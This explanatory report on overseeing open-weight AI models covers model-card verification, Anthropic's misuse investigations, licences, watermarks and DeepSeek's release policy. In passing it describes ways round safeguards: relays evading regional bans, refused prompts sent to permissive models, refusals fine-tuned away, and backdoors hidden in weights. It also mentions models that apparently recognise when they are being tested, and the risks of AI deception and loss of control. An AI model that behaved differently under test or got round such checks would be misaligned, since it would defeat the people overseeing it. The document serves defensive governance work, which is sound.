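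A model may still recognise a test when it is run locally. *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (Geo.tv, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash often appeared to recognise that it was being tested in Fangcun AI's 34 evaluations. With the weights, researchers could look for internal activity that accompanies signs of recognition, suppress it and see whether the model's behaviour changes, much as others have done with refusals. Fangcun AI could not have tried this because it worked through DeepSeek's API.

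A backdoor can be even harder to rule out, because the model behaves normally until it receives the right input. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* says American officials fear that Chinese models contain backdoors for stealing users' information, but that nobody has shown this with solid evidence. Published weights give outsiders a better chance of finding a backdoor, but failing to find one doesn't prove that there is none.

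Even a successful check may come too late to influence the release. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and NIST (2026), the agency that includes CAISI, released the assessment on 17 July, when the model had already been available to download for a month. If CAISI had found a serious danger, Z.ai could not have recalled the copies, but the findings could still help companies that were choosing a model or adding their own safeguards.

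A developer can avoid this problem by giving outside testers secure white-box access before it publishes the weights. The testers could then fine-tune the model and examine its internals while the developer can still change or cancel the release. After publication, everyone else could check the testers' work.

### What outsiders can now check for themselves

The table applies this to the kinds of statements a model card may contain, assuming the outsider has enough computing power and a genuine copy of the weights.

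| Statement | What an outsider can do | What still rests on the developer's word |
|---|---|---|
| A score on a public benchmark | Rerun it, if the developer gives the prompt and settings | Whether the model trained on the questions |
| The refusal rate of the published weights | Send the same requests, or harder ones | The result on any requests the developer keeps private |
| What the model can do after modification | Repeat the modification or try a stronger one | Results that depend on private training data |
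| The removal of dangerous texts from the training data | Test what the model knows | What the filter removed and what it missed |
| The performance of a filter on the developer's service | Send requests to the service, since the weights don't include the filter | How the filter works and when it changes |
| Approval of the release because it adds little risk | Compare the model with others available at the time | What the developer knew and why it went ahead |

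A developer can make more of its claims checkable by publishing its prompts, settings and test code along with the weights. It can also let an outside group rerun its private tests and report whether the scores match. Outsiders would still need access to the developer's internal records to learn about tests or model versions it never mentioned.

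## Monitoring, incident reports and the tracing of copies

Outsiders can test published weights to learn what a model can do, but not what people are doing with it. That requires access to real requests or the accounts behind them, and the operator of a hosted model can see both. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes misuse of Claude that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases of biological research that could support weapons development.

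### From a blocked request to a public report

In May 2026, a classifier on Anthropic's service blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that affected how it spreads and evades the immune system. Such research can help vaccine developers, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians, yet they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic therefore investigated further, although the classifier had blocked every exchange about the application.

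The investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers access to language models. The researchers were in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, and the platform sent their traffic through American servers to get around the restriction. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed government authorities and the other AI companies affected. It later published the case without naming the institutions or countries.

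A count of blocked requests would have missed much of the activity in the other cases. In the third case, a customer of a reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The classifier didn't block this because the project aimed to weaken the virus. The fourth and fifth cases involved toxins, and most of that work wasn't blocked either, because Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices from making known weapons. Anthropic concludes that to recognise such misuse, it also needs information about accounts and institutions and has to retain some data.

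Account histories matter in other fields too. An Iranian group used free accounts across 16 single-person organisations to build malware and phishing pages. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the group split the work across smaller sessions. An investigator could connect those sessions only because they all ran on Anthropic's service.

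Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists in the biology cases intended harm or that the cases show an imminent threat. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, went further, calling the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models (The New York Times, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). Anthropic's more cautious reading fits the published evidence better, but outsiders can't check either reading against the conversations.

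A hosted provider can also publish regular counts. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* lists about 52,000 appeals against bans of all kinds in the second half of 2025, about 1,700 of which succeeded. It also lists 5,005 pieces of content the company reported to NCMEC, the American clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material. These figures measure what Anthropic detected and did, so a rise could mean more misuse or better detection.

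Anthropic also can't see everything that happens on its own service. The operator of the research platform returned within days of the bans. Its customers kept reaching Claude through partners with "zero data retention", under which the content of requests isn't kept. When Claude would refuse a prompt, the platform sent it to a more permissive model instead. Anthropic discovered this but couldn't see the answers those models gave.

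### The same investigation on a private copy

If the researchers had instead downloaded an open-weight model and run it at their institute, its developer would have had almost no information about what they did at any stage.

| Stage | What Anthropic had | What the developer of a self-hosted model has |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a problem | A classifier that checked each request | No requests to check |
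| Connecting users | Account records and network addresses | At most, records of downloads from its own page |
| Reconstructing the work | Messages from many of the accounts | Nothing, unless the user shares the logs |
| Stopping the work | Account bans and partners who closed the relays | No account to ban and no way to switch off the copy |
| Warning others | The findings of its investigation | Whatever somebody else has reported |

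The developer could still write "We are not aware of any misuse of this model" in a report, and this could be true even if thousands of people were misusing private copies. A closed provider's statement that it found no misuse is stronger evidence, as long as the provider explains how it looked.

One of Anthropic's cases involved both a hosted model and local ones. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks and can write a dossier on any phone number without a court order. Anthropic found the project because the consultant wrote the software with Claude, and it banned the account. The ban had no effect on the surveillance because the finished platform uses models on local computers.

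A developer could add usage reporting to the software it supplies for running the model, but users could turn it off or choose other software, and many would want to. *Open AI in the Wild*, a 2026 study of the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA, found that people run models locally partly to control where their data goes. It also describes users who see the ability to bypass safeguards as a benefit, because they reject a company's right to decide what they may do.

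The American standards agency NIST examined the wider problem in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, AI 800-4, March 2026). The report draws on three workshops with more than 200 participants and a review of 87 papers. One participant said that open-weight models are "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". This is one expert's opinion, but several of the papers agree that decentralised use makes it harder to learn about a model's effects. According to one of them, developers don't know how customers use their models unless the company deploying the model collects that information and passes it on.

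### Corrections and recalls

When a developer corrects a flaw in published weights, the correction reaches users of derivatives only after several more steps. Suppose a bank uses a compressed, fine-tuned version of a model. The person who fine-tuned it has to repeat the training on the corrected weights, because replacing the original file does not change a derivative. Somebody then has to compress the new version, and the bank has to test and install it. If each of the three parties acts in 80 per cent of cases, the fix reaches only about half of these users (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

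Announcing the flaw can also help attackers. The operator of a hosted model can repair it before publishing the details. If the model's weights are public, attackers can learn from the announcement about a weakness that many running copies still have. In October 2026 guidance for companies that run open-weight models, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise them to assess the impact of newly published weaknesses and reduce the risk promptly, since adversaries may use the same information, according to Help Net Security. A developer could warn known hosts privately before the public announcement, although this wouldn't reach people with private copies.

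A useful correction notice identifies the affected files exactly, describes the failure and includes a test that operators can run. The developer should also state whether a filter or a changed system prompt offers protection in the meantime, and whether it has checked any derivatives. It shouldn't promise to withdraw the model if a serious danger appears, because only a closed provider can keep that promise.

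### What hosts, researchers and databases can report

Companies that host an open-weight model as a service come closest to replacing the developer's own monitoring, because they can log requests, ban accounts and tell the developer what they found. A developer could require such reports in a commercial agreement, where its licence allows it. But Rao and colleagues note that logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and that its contracts may promise business customers privacy. Hosts could avoid much of these problems by reporting totals and anonymised cases.

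Even good reports from hosts would leave out the people with the strongest reasons to hide. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a model, 100 through hosts and 900 on their own computers. If the hosts catch 60 of the 100, they catch 60 per cent of the people misusing the model on their services but only 6 per cent of the total. A developer that publishes the hosts' figures should say what share of the model's use they cover, or say that it doesn't know.

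Public derivatives are easier to monitor. A developer can search Hugging Face for models that list one of its own as their parent, test the most downloaded ones and look for signs that someone has removed their refusals. CBS News found more than 8,000 models there by searching for "abliterated", a common term for models whose refusals have been removed. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to watch for new variants of the models they use and for changes to the repositories that distribute them.

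The 8,000 search results show that modified models are easy to find, but not how many people misuse them. Some of the models may be compressed versions of one another, and some may have hardly any users. The search also misses derivatives that people keep private, share elsewhere or publish without naming the parent. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that with each generation of derivatives, the original developer knows less about what people are running.

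A contact address is easy to provide and can bring in information that searches miss. Researchers who find a jailbreak, companies whose copies behave strangely and people harmed by a model all need somewhere to send a report. The address is of little use if nobody answers. The security company Mindgard spent a week jailbreaking a Kimi 2.6 model and then told Moonshot, the model's developer. Mindgard said it had heard nothing back, and Moonshot didn't reply to CBS News's request for comment either. Moonshot may have acted on the warning without replying, but Mindgard had no way of knowing.

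A developer should acknowledge incident reports, say which versions of the model it has checked and publish its decisions. The number of reports is a poor measure of misuse, however, because the people misusing a model are the least likely to report it.

Shared databases collect incidents from many developers. Rao and colleagues mention three, run by the OECD, the Partnership on AI and MIT. Each uses its own definition of an incident, so adding or comparing their totals makes little sense. Workshop participants complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, and that it was unclear where to report a model's bad behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Databases can also miss harm spread thinly over thousands of people, none of whom notices a pattern.

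Open-weight models also make it harder to identify the model involved in an incident. A scam victim usually can't tell which model wrote the email they received. Even an investigator who finds a model on a suspect's computer may not know which version it is or who altered it. Entries in incident databases would help more if they recorded the exact file, any host, and any known modifications. Some laws require developers to report serious incidents, but developers can report only the incidents they hear about.

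### Licences and acceptable-use policies

A licence sets the terms on which other people may use a developer's model. Some licences contain or refer to an acceptable-use policy, which lists forbidden uses such as fraud or weapons development.

Many open-weight models come with no list of prohibited uses. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) found licences with behavioural restrictions on 12.1 per cent of the models on Hugging Face and open-source licences on 61.5 per cent. It names Alibaba's Qwen, Mistral, IBM's Granite and Microsoft's Phi among the prominent families whose open-source licences had no such restrictions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports custom licences with use restrictions on 17.8 per cent of the models it reviewed, and a separate use policy on another 3.4 per cent, all of them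 from Google's Gemma family. It also warns that attaching such a policy to a standard open-source licence is contradictory, because the licence permits what the policy forbids.

Hosts can sometimes enforce these terms even when the developer can't. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face removed a model fine-tuned to sing in the voice of China's leader, Xi Jinping. Staff justified the removal by pointing to one of the components used to make the model, which had a custom licence that ruled out political uses. They could do this because the model was public and they could trace it to that component, and neither is true of a private copy.

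A restriction reaches later users only if each person who publishes a derivative repeats it. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens, using records of 2,142,823 public models collected from Hugging Face in October 2025. It identifies 1,033,781 links between parent models and derivatives, covering fine-tuning, merging, compression and other changes. It uses a rule-based program to detect ethical-use restrictions in each model's licence information. When people checked a sample, 96 per cent of the restrictions the program had flagged were real, and it had found 91 per cent of those present.

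Xu and colleagues started from 1,916 models that carried restrictions and had no recorded parent, and followed 133,812 descendants through up to ten steps. A fine-tuned version of the original is one step away, and a compressed version of that fine-tuned model is two. The share of descendants still showing a restriction fell with a half-life of 1.31 steps:

share remaining after h steps ≈ 2^(−h/1.31)

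On this curve, 59 per cent of models still show a restriction after one step, 35 per cent after two and 20 per cent after three. The pattern is broadly similar for the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

The researchers also measured how often public information showed which restrictions applied to a model. They counted a model as auditable if the evidence was neither missing nor ambiguous. After one step, 38 per cent of models were auditable. The share rose above half at some of the next three steps, then fell to 26 per cent after six and 9 per cent after seven. Xu and colleagues call the point where it drops below 20 per cent the "governance horizon", which here is seven steps. The horizon is also seven steps with a 10 per cent threshold, but six with a 30 per cent threshold.

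These figures are about visible notices. A restriction may still be legally binding after its notice has disappeared, and a missing notice doesn't show that anyone has misused the model. But a company that has never seen the restriction can't follow it, and may wrongly assume that everything is allowed.

Merging adds slightly to the loss. When some parents carried restrictions and others didn't, the merged model received a more permissive licence in 6.6 per cent of cases, compared with 4.5 per cent when all parents carried restrictions. Both figures are small, so most of the loss must have other causes. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that model cards get shorter and are more often generated automatically from one generation to the next, and that licences become more permissive even where the original terms forbid it. Gemma's licence, for example, requires anyone who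 passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement.

Other studies find the same carelessness, including honest mistakes. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) reports a licence risk or conflict for 55.46 per cent of the models it analysed, but attributes most of these to poor record-keeping on the model's page. A smaller group had plainly wrong labels, such as a derivative of Llama 3 offered under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) calls the loss or replacement of licence obligations "license laundering".

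*Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes speech models for Central Kurdish that researchers fine-tuned from the weights of F5-TTS and then published. The licence for the F5-TTS code allows commercial use, but the licence for its weights doesn't. That restriction appears in neither the model card nor the dataset card, though nobody seems to have meant to mislead. A Kurdish company could build a product on these models without realising that it lacked permission.

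Xu and colleagues estimate that copying restrictions automatically from parent to derivative would move the horizon only with nearly complete enforcement, because some chains have no declared terms at the top to copy. Hugging Face could instead require every uploader to declare the terms, including for those chains, which would help even with moderate enforcement. Xu and colleagues also compared the models with software packages on PyPI, where one package refers explicitly to another, and found no similar collapse. The comparison is loose because it used a different measure of restrictiveness, but it suggests that openness alone doesn't cause the loss.

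### Labels on outputs

Even if nobody can watch a private copy, it might be possible to tell where its outputs came from. A watermark is a pattern in text, images or sound that people don't notice but a program can detect. Some laws require AI companies to label what their systems produce.

A text model gives every possible next word a probability, and the software picks one. In a common watermarking method, before picking a word, the operator's software uses a secret key and the preceding words to split the vocabulary into two halves, called green and red, and makes the green words slightly more likely. The lists change with every word, so the text looks ordinary to a reader, but anyone with the key can count the green words.

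In 200 words of unmarked text, about 100 should be green, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. If a detector finds 140, the count is 5.7 standard deviations above the expected number, which would happen by chance in about one in 100 million unmarked texts. Short passages are harder to judge because they contain fewer words, and rewriting a text can weaken the pattern.

The software that picks the words adds this watermark, so text from a local copy run with ordinary software doesn't have it. The statement "All outputs carry a watermark" in a model card therefore applies only to the developer's service, unless the card explains how the watermark got into the weights.

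Developers can try to build a watermark into the weights, either by training the model on watermarked text until it favours the watermark's "green" words by itself, or by making small, secret changes to the weights that leave a statistical trace in everything the model writes. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen et al., 2025) tested whether existing methods survived merging, compression and fine-tuning, all of which people do for ordinary reasons, and concluded that they were not durable.

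MarkTune, a method published in December 2025, builds on the second approach. During extra training, it rewards the model for text in which the secret trace is easy to detect and penalises any loss of quality. Its developers report that the trace is almost as detectable as a watermark added by a service, and that it withstands paraphrasing and fine-tuning attacks. The reported results are a clear improvement, but many tamper-resistant safeguards have failed when other researchers attacked them, which is a reason to wait for independent tests.

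Tse and colleagues warn that people can remove watermarks built into the weights by fine-tuning the model, editing the weights or changing how the model runs. They can also switch to a model that never had a watermark. A durable watermark would still help identify text from people who don't bother to remove it, which may be most people. Finding the watermark is good evidence that a text came from the model or one of its derivatives, but its absence is not evidence that a person wrote the text.

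### Hashes and signatures

Before relying on a model card, a user needs to know whether it describes the file they have. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, helps them check. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters for a file of any size, and changing a single weight produces a completely different code. If the developer publishes the hash of its weights, anyone can calculate the hash of their own copy and compare the two.

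An attacker who replaces the file on a download page may also be able to replace the hash printed beside it. A digital signature guards against this. The developer signs the hash with a private key that only it holds, and users check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the developer approved this exact file, as long as users got the public key from a trustworthy source and nobody has stolen the private key.

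The Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance advises companies to "establish provenance before behavior". They should confirm by signature that the file is the one its developer published before they test what it does, because "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". If a model has no signature, the company should record its integrity as an open risk.

The two companies have good reason to put this check first. Help Net Security describes recent experiments in which researchers hid backdoors in open-weight models, in one case by changing about 0.02 per cent of the parameters. Ordinary tests can easily miss such a change, but comparing hashes would catch it. A signature offers no protection if the original developer's file contains the backdoor. A matching hash confirms only that the tests in the model card were run on the same weights, not that the model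 is safe.

A complete check covers more than the weights. A model usually comes with files that control how it divides text into pieces and how the software formats a conversation. Someone could alter these files without changing the weights, so the developer should publish a signed list with the hash of every file in the release.

### A compressed copy that doesn't match

An invented model, Heron, has 70 billion weights. Its developer stores each one in two bytes, so the file takes up 140 gigabytes. The model card lists a hash beginning 7c41 and a refusal rate of 62 per cent (310 of 500 harmful requests). A small company can't run a file that large, but it finds "Heron, 4-bit" on another user's page. This version stores each weight in half a byte, so the file takes up about 35 gigabytes.

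The other user has rounded the weights to save this space. Neighbouring weights of 0.7312 and 0.7604, for example, might both have become 0.75. The company calculates the file's hash, which begins e09a and doesn't match the original's. Every compressed copy has a different hash from the original, so the mismatch can't help the company tell whether this one has a backdoor.

The company runs the same 500 requests on its compressed copy, which refuses 265 of them, or 53 per cent. The drop from the card's 62 per cent may come from the rounding or from something else the user did. Whatever the cause, 53 per cent is the refusal rate for the company's model. The company also needs to retest the card's other results, such as the scores after adversarial modification, before it can rely on them.

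The company can remove much of the doubt by downloading the original weights, checking them against the signed hash and compressing them itself. It then knows where they came from and how they changed, though it still has to rerun the tests. If the other user has published the exact software and settings, the company can also repeat the compression and compare the result with hash e09a. This works only if the software produces an identical file every time.

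Heron's developer could spare every user this work by releasing its own compressed versions, each with a signature and test results. It can't do this for every version others make, but many people would probably choose an official 4-bit file. Anyone who publishes another derivative can give the parent file's hash, describe the changes and list which of the developer's tests they have repeated.

### Tracing a file to its parent

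When a file has no reliable description, a lineage test can estimate which model it came from by looking for similarities. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only a little, so a derivative's weights tend to stay much closer to its parent's than to an unrelated model's. A tester who can't see the weights can compare how the models answer a set of unusual questions, but this is weaker evidence because unrelated models may have learned the same answers.

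Such tests could repair some of the broken records on Hugging Face. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) proposes using fingerprints to fill in missing information about models. It also looks for chains in which a licence with behavioural restrictions precedes one without them, a sign that somebody has dropped required terms. Xu and colleagues took their family links from what uploaders disclosed publicly, so they couldn't follow derivatives whose makers hid the parent model. A lineage test might find some of those derivatives.

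The result is a probability, and it gets less certain after heavy retraining or a merger of several models. Comparing weights also fails for a model trained from scratch on another model's answers, because the two share no weights. If the company with the unknown 4-bit file found a strong match with Heron, it would know which licence to read and which correction notices to follow. It would still have to rerun the safety tests, because the match would not show what else had changed in the file.

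## Open-weight releases in developers' safety frameworks

Because a developer can't monitor, correct or recall private copies, it has to settle most questions about a model's safety before it publishes the weights. Some developers explain how they decide in a safety framework, a published set of rules covering which risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a stated level. If a hosted model turns out to have a dangerous ability, a framework can require stricter filters, vetted customers and closer monitoring, but these safeguards don't carry over to downloaded copies.

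Suppose a framework lets a company release a model if testers can get dangerous help on no more than 5 of 100 tasks. The model can help with 40, but its refusals and the service's filters together reduce that to 3, so it passes as a hosted service. On a private copy without the filters, testers get help on 20 tasks, and on all 40 after they fine-tune the refusals away. The model would therefore fail as an open-weight release, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the filters and remove the refusals.

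Rules for publishing weights need to count only the safeguards stored in the weights, and to allow for dangers that the tests missed.

### DeepSeek's separate decision about weights

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published the 12-page *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*. ChinaTechNews reported that observers had described it as China's first such policy written specifically for open-weight releases. The policy treats the hosted service and the downloadable weights as two channels with separate risk assessments. A model approved for DeepSeek's website or API still needs a second approval before the company can publish its weights (Exame, 2026).

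DeepSeek says in the policy that it remains committed to open weights, and it has not named any model it intends to withhold. Its reasons, according to 程, include faster research, outside scrutiny, local control of data and less dependence on any single provider. The policy does allow DeepSeek to offer its best model only as a service, which would leave people who run their own copies with an older or weaker one.

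观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reported that DeepSeek had removed the document from its website by 4 December, and relied on copies that social media users had saved. Other press accounts don't mention a removal, and DeepSeek may have just moved or revised the file. A dated copy would help anyone who wants to hold the company to the policy.

The policy covers four areas of risk:

- cyberattacks, especially large-scale ones
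- chemical and biological risks, meaning help with designing, obtaining, releasing or spreading such weapons
- harmful manipulation, through persuasion or deception of large numbers of people or of important decision-makers
- loss of control, where an AI system drifts from its goals and people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut it down.

In each area, DeepSeek's evaluators assess what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel reduce the risk enough. 刘 (2026), *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, uses deception as an example, distinguishing a model that can deceive people but has no tendency to do so from one that has the tendency. This distinction is useful for a hosted model but less reassuring for published weights, because someone who downloads the model can train the tendency into it.

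### Three levels

DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading models available only through a service. Based on this comparison, it assigns the model one of three levels in each risk area.

| Level | How the model compares in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
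| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier reference | A red-line analysis, safeguards, tests without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with or above the frontier reference | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. At L2, the company must also prioritize safeguards that still work after publication, according to 程. These could include filtering dangerous texts out of the training data, but not an input filter on DeepSeek's servers.

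TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) points out that an overall benchmark ranking doesn't decide the level. An invented example shows why this is sensible. Each score is the number of tasks completed out of 100, and a higher score means a more dangerous ability.

| Risk area | New model | Strongest open-weight model | Frontier reference | Level |
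|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 52 | 48 | 70 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 35 | 41 | 60 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 66 | 58 | 64 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 20 | 33 | 45 | L1 |
| Average | 43 | 45 | 60 | |

The new model is slightly weaker on average than what people can already download, so a rule based on the average would send it through the standard procedure. But it is better at manipulation than the frontier reference. ChinaTechNews reports that reaching L3 in any one area triggers the strictest requirements, so DeepSeek couldn't publish this model without showing a safety margin.

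Press accounts disagree about what puts a model at L1. 程 writes that its risk must be below that of the strongest open-weight model, whereas 刘 and 观察者网 write that its capabilities must be. This difference could change the level of a model like V4 Pro 0813. Concordia AI found its dangerous capabilities below those of the strongest open-weight models, which would make it L1 on capability. But it also found that jailbreaks considerably weakened the model's safeguards, which a comparison of risk would have to take into account.

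### Testing without guardrails

Before publishing any weights, DeepSeek has to test the model in all four areas without the safeguards on its service. This is clearly better than testing the hosted chatbot and assuming the results carry over, because the tested model matches what someone gets by downloading the weights and running them unchanged.

Switching off the service's guardrails doesn't produce what a skilled attacker can get from the model. The accounts by 程, 刘 and TechNode describe that step, but none of them mentions fine-tuning the model to remove its refusals or improve its dangerous skills. OpenAI tested copies of gpt-oss fine-tuned in both ways before releasing the model.

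Testing a model with its refusals in place could put it at the wrong level. Suppose a new model completes 40 tasks as released and 55 after fine-tuning, while the strongest open-weight model completes 48 as released and 50 after fine-tuning. The new model would be L1 if both were tested as released, but it would be L2 and need a red-line analysis if both were tested after fine-tuning. To avoid this error, DeepSeek would have to modify both models in the same way before comparing them.

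Testing the frontier models has the opposite problem. DeepSeek can reach its rivals' closed models only through their services, where filters and refusals may hide some of the models' capabilities, making the frontier reference look weaker than it is and placing some of DeepSeek's models at L3 when they belong at L2. This error is on the cautious side, but it may tempt a company to argue that its rival's true score must be higher.

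Even well-run tests can't reliably rank models that score almost the same. If the new model completes 47 tasks and the strongest open-weight model completes 48, the difference could be due to chance. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and sets no fixed numerical limits, so its experts could treat such a model as L2 to be safe, or treat it as L1 without outsiders being able to cite a rule against it.

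### Levels that move with rivals

A model's level can fall even if the model doesn't change. Suppose DeepSeek's new model completes 52 cyberattack tasks and the best open-weight model completes 48, so DeepSeek's model is L2. Two months later, a competitor publishes the weights of a model that completes 55. DeepSeek's model is now L1, and the company can publish it after a standard assessment.

The boundary between L2 and L3 moves in the same way. A model that scores 66 for manipulation is at L3 while the frontier reference scores 64, but drops to L2 once a rival offers a service that scores 70. The new service doesn't make DeepSeek's weights any safer to publish. The service's operator can monitor and ban users, so it may still be harder to misuse than downloaded weights.

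The moving boundary at L1 follows marginal-risk reasoning. By definition, an L1 model scores below the best current open-weight model, so releasing it can't raise the highest open-weight score, and withholding it would deprive honest users of its benefits.

DeepSeek's system handles small increments better than a rule that looks only at how much each release adds. In the earlier example of six developers who publish models in turn, each model would be at least L2 under DeepSeek's rules because it beats the best model before it. Each developer would have to compare its model with the red lines, and the sixth model should fail that comparison.

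This only works if other developers have similar rules. If one of them publishes a dangerous model without any such analysis, it raises the reference point for everyone, and DeepSeek could then release a model just below it at L1. 程 reports that DeepSeek records a release's marginal and cumulative contributions to risk, along with the severity, likelihood and uncertainty of each harm. DeepSeek could notice the problem from those records, though not from the levels alone.

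OpenAI and Meta let competitors' releases affect their limits before DeepSeek did. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Meta's first framework, from February 2025, reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a dangerous model might not reach that level if it only matched what others had already released.

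### Red lines and the safety margin

The red lines are the part of DeepSeek's policy meant to stay fixed when rivals advance. According to 观察者网, DeepSeek takes them from version 2.0 of the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. There are five red lines across the four risk areas. The first version of that framework, published in July 2025, also had yellow lines as early warnings. The two sets of lines defined a green zone for routine release, a yellow zone for release under stronger controls and a red zone in which a developer should suspend development or release.

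A red-line analysis covers the combination of where the model will run, who might cause harm with it, and which of its abilities would help them. For a hosted model, an analyst might consider a beginner who wants to make a toxin, has to get past two filters and risks losing the account. If the same model's weights are released, the analyst has to assume that the beginner faces no filters, has unlimited time and may be using a version that an expert has already modified. The hosted model may therefore stay clear of the red line when the released weights do not, even though the model's abilities are the same.

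In Z.AI and Concordia AI's framework for open-weight models, Tse and colleagues argue more directly for a lower risk limit on models a developer publishes than on models it hosts. This can lead to the same decision as DeepSeek's analysis. For example, if the unacceptable level of risk is 60 on some scale and a service's safeguards reliably take off 15 points, a developer could host a model that scored just under 75 without safeguards, but publish one only if it scored under 60. Outsiders can see a separate lower limit. DeepSeek's analysis gives the company more freedom to fit the decision to the model, but outsiders have to trust that it used that freedom well.

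At L3, DeepSeek can publish the weights only if the remaining risk is far enough below the red line. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* adds that the company must keep traceable written records of this margin. A margin makes sense especially for weights, because people may find better ways to train or use them years later. For example, if a model is 2 points below a red line and a new fine-tuning method adds 5, every existing copy crosses it.

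It is unclear how wide the margin has to be. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek sets no fixed number, and the Bulgarian news article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* quotes the policy as basing the red lines mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion. This accurately reflects the state of the science, because nobody can yet convert a benchmark score into a probability of catastrophe. But two careful teams could therefore examine the same L3 model and disagree about whether to publish it.

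### When the risk is too high

If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek won't go ahead with the release. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), it may instead pause the release, switch to another version of the model, or remove the dangerous capability.

Pausing the release keeps the weights on DeepSeek's servers, and a smaller version may lack the ability that caused concern. Removing a capability is harder to rely on, because other researchers have quickly restored supposedly unlearned knowledge. DeepSeek would need to show that the capability stays away after fine-tuning, and then repeat the full assessment on the altered model.

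Alibaba and Tencent have recently chosen this third option. 观察者网 reports that both companies took steps to reduce their advanced models' ability to help with cyberattacks because of the risks of publishing weights. If these steps only make a model refuse such requests, the reduction will probably not last. If they weaken the model's knowledge of software flaws, it will also be less useful to defenders. Each company should therefore publish scores for both attack and defence, before and after an attempt to train the ability back in.

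A staged release is a milder precaution, in which DeepSeek would first offer a model to vetted testers or through its service, then publish the weights once it had seen how people used and attacked the model. The incomplete outside testing of Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows that a short first stage may achieve little. At L2, DeepSeek only has to "consider" a staged release, so it can decide against one. A firmer rule would set a minimum period and specify which findings would stop the next stage.

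The levels apply to publication and barely cover the period before it. 观察者网 reports that DeepSeek also assesses risks during training and before major updates, and 程 reports that it protects its systems against weight theft. This protection matters most for an L3 model that the company has decided to withhold, since a thief could release it anyway. Closed developers have gone further during development. OpenAI paused some internal training until it could meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed the first training run for its next generation of models from November 2026 to January, according to 刘.

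### Who decides

DeepSeek's ethics committee must approve publishing weights at L2 and L3. The committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It also supervises the whole policy, reviews major changes to it and receives reports of serious incidents.

ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek requires strict independence between the teams that evaluate safety and those that manage releases. This makes it harder for a product manager to soften a test result under pressure. The committee that acts on the result is less independent, because it includes members of the model and product teams, and everyone on it works for the company that wants to release the model. It may invite outside experts when it considers this necessary.

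Concordia AI has an unusually large influence for an outside organisation. It helped write the red lines that DeepSeek uses, assessed V4 Pro 0813, and wrote a separate framework with Z.AI. Shared standards make it easier to compare two developers' decisions, but if Concordia AI has overlooked a danger, several companies may overlook it too. That is a good reason for DeepSeek to have some future assessments done by an organisation that did not help write the red lines.

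刘 doubts whether companies will keep their safety commitments when these conflict with commercial interests. The first DeepSeek model to reach L3 will be the most informative test. If the company publishes the weights, outsiders can at least check the model's abilities; otherwise, they may never learn that it exists.

### What the model cards will contain

DeepSeek promises to publish a model card with every general-purpose model and a technical report where appropriate. According to 程, the documents must cover at least:

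- the model's name, version, release date and provider
- its architecture, size, context length (how much text it can handle at once) and the kinds of input and output it supports
- how DeepSeek distributes it and under what licence
- its intended uses and known limits
- the data used in training, and how DeepSeek handled personal information in it
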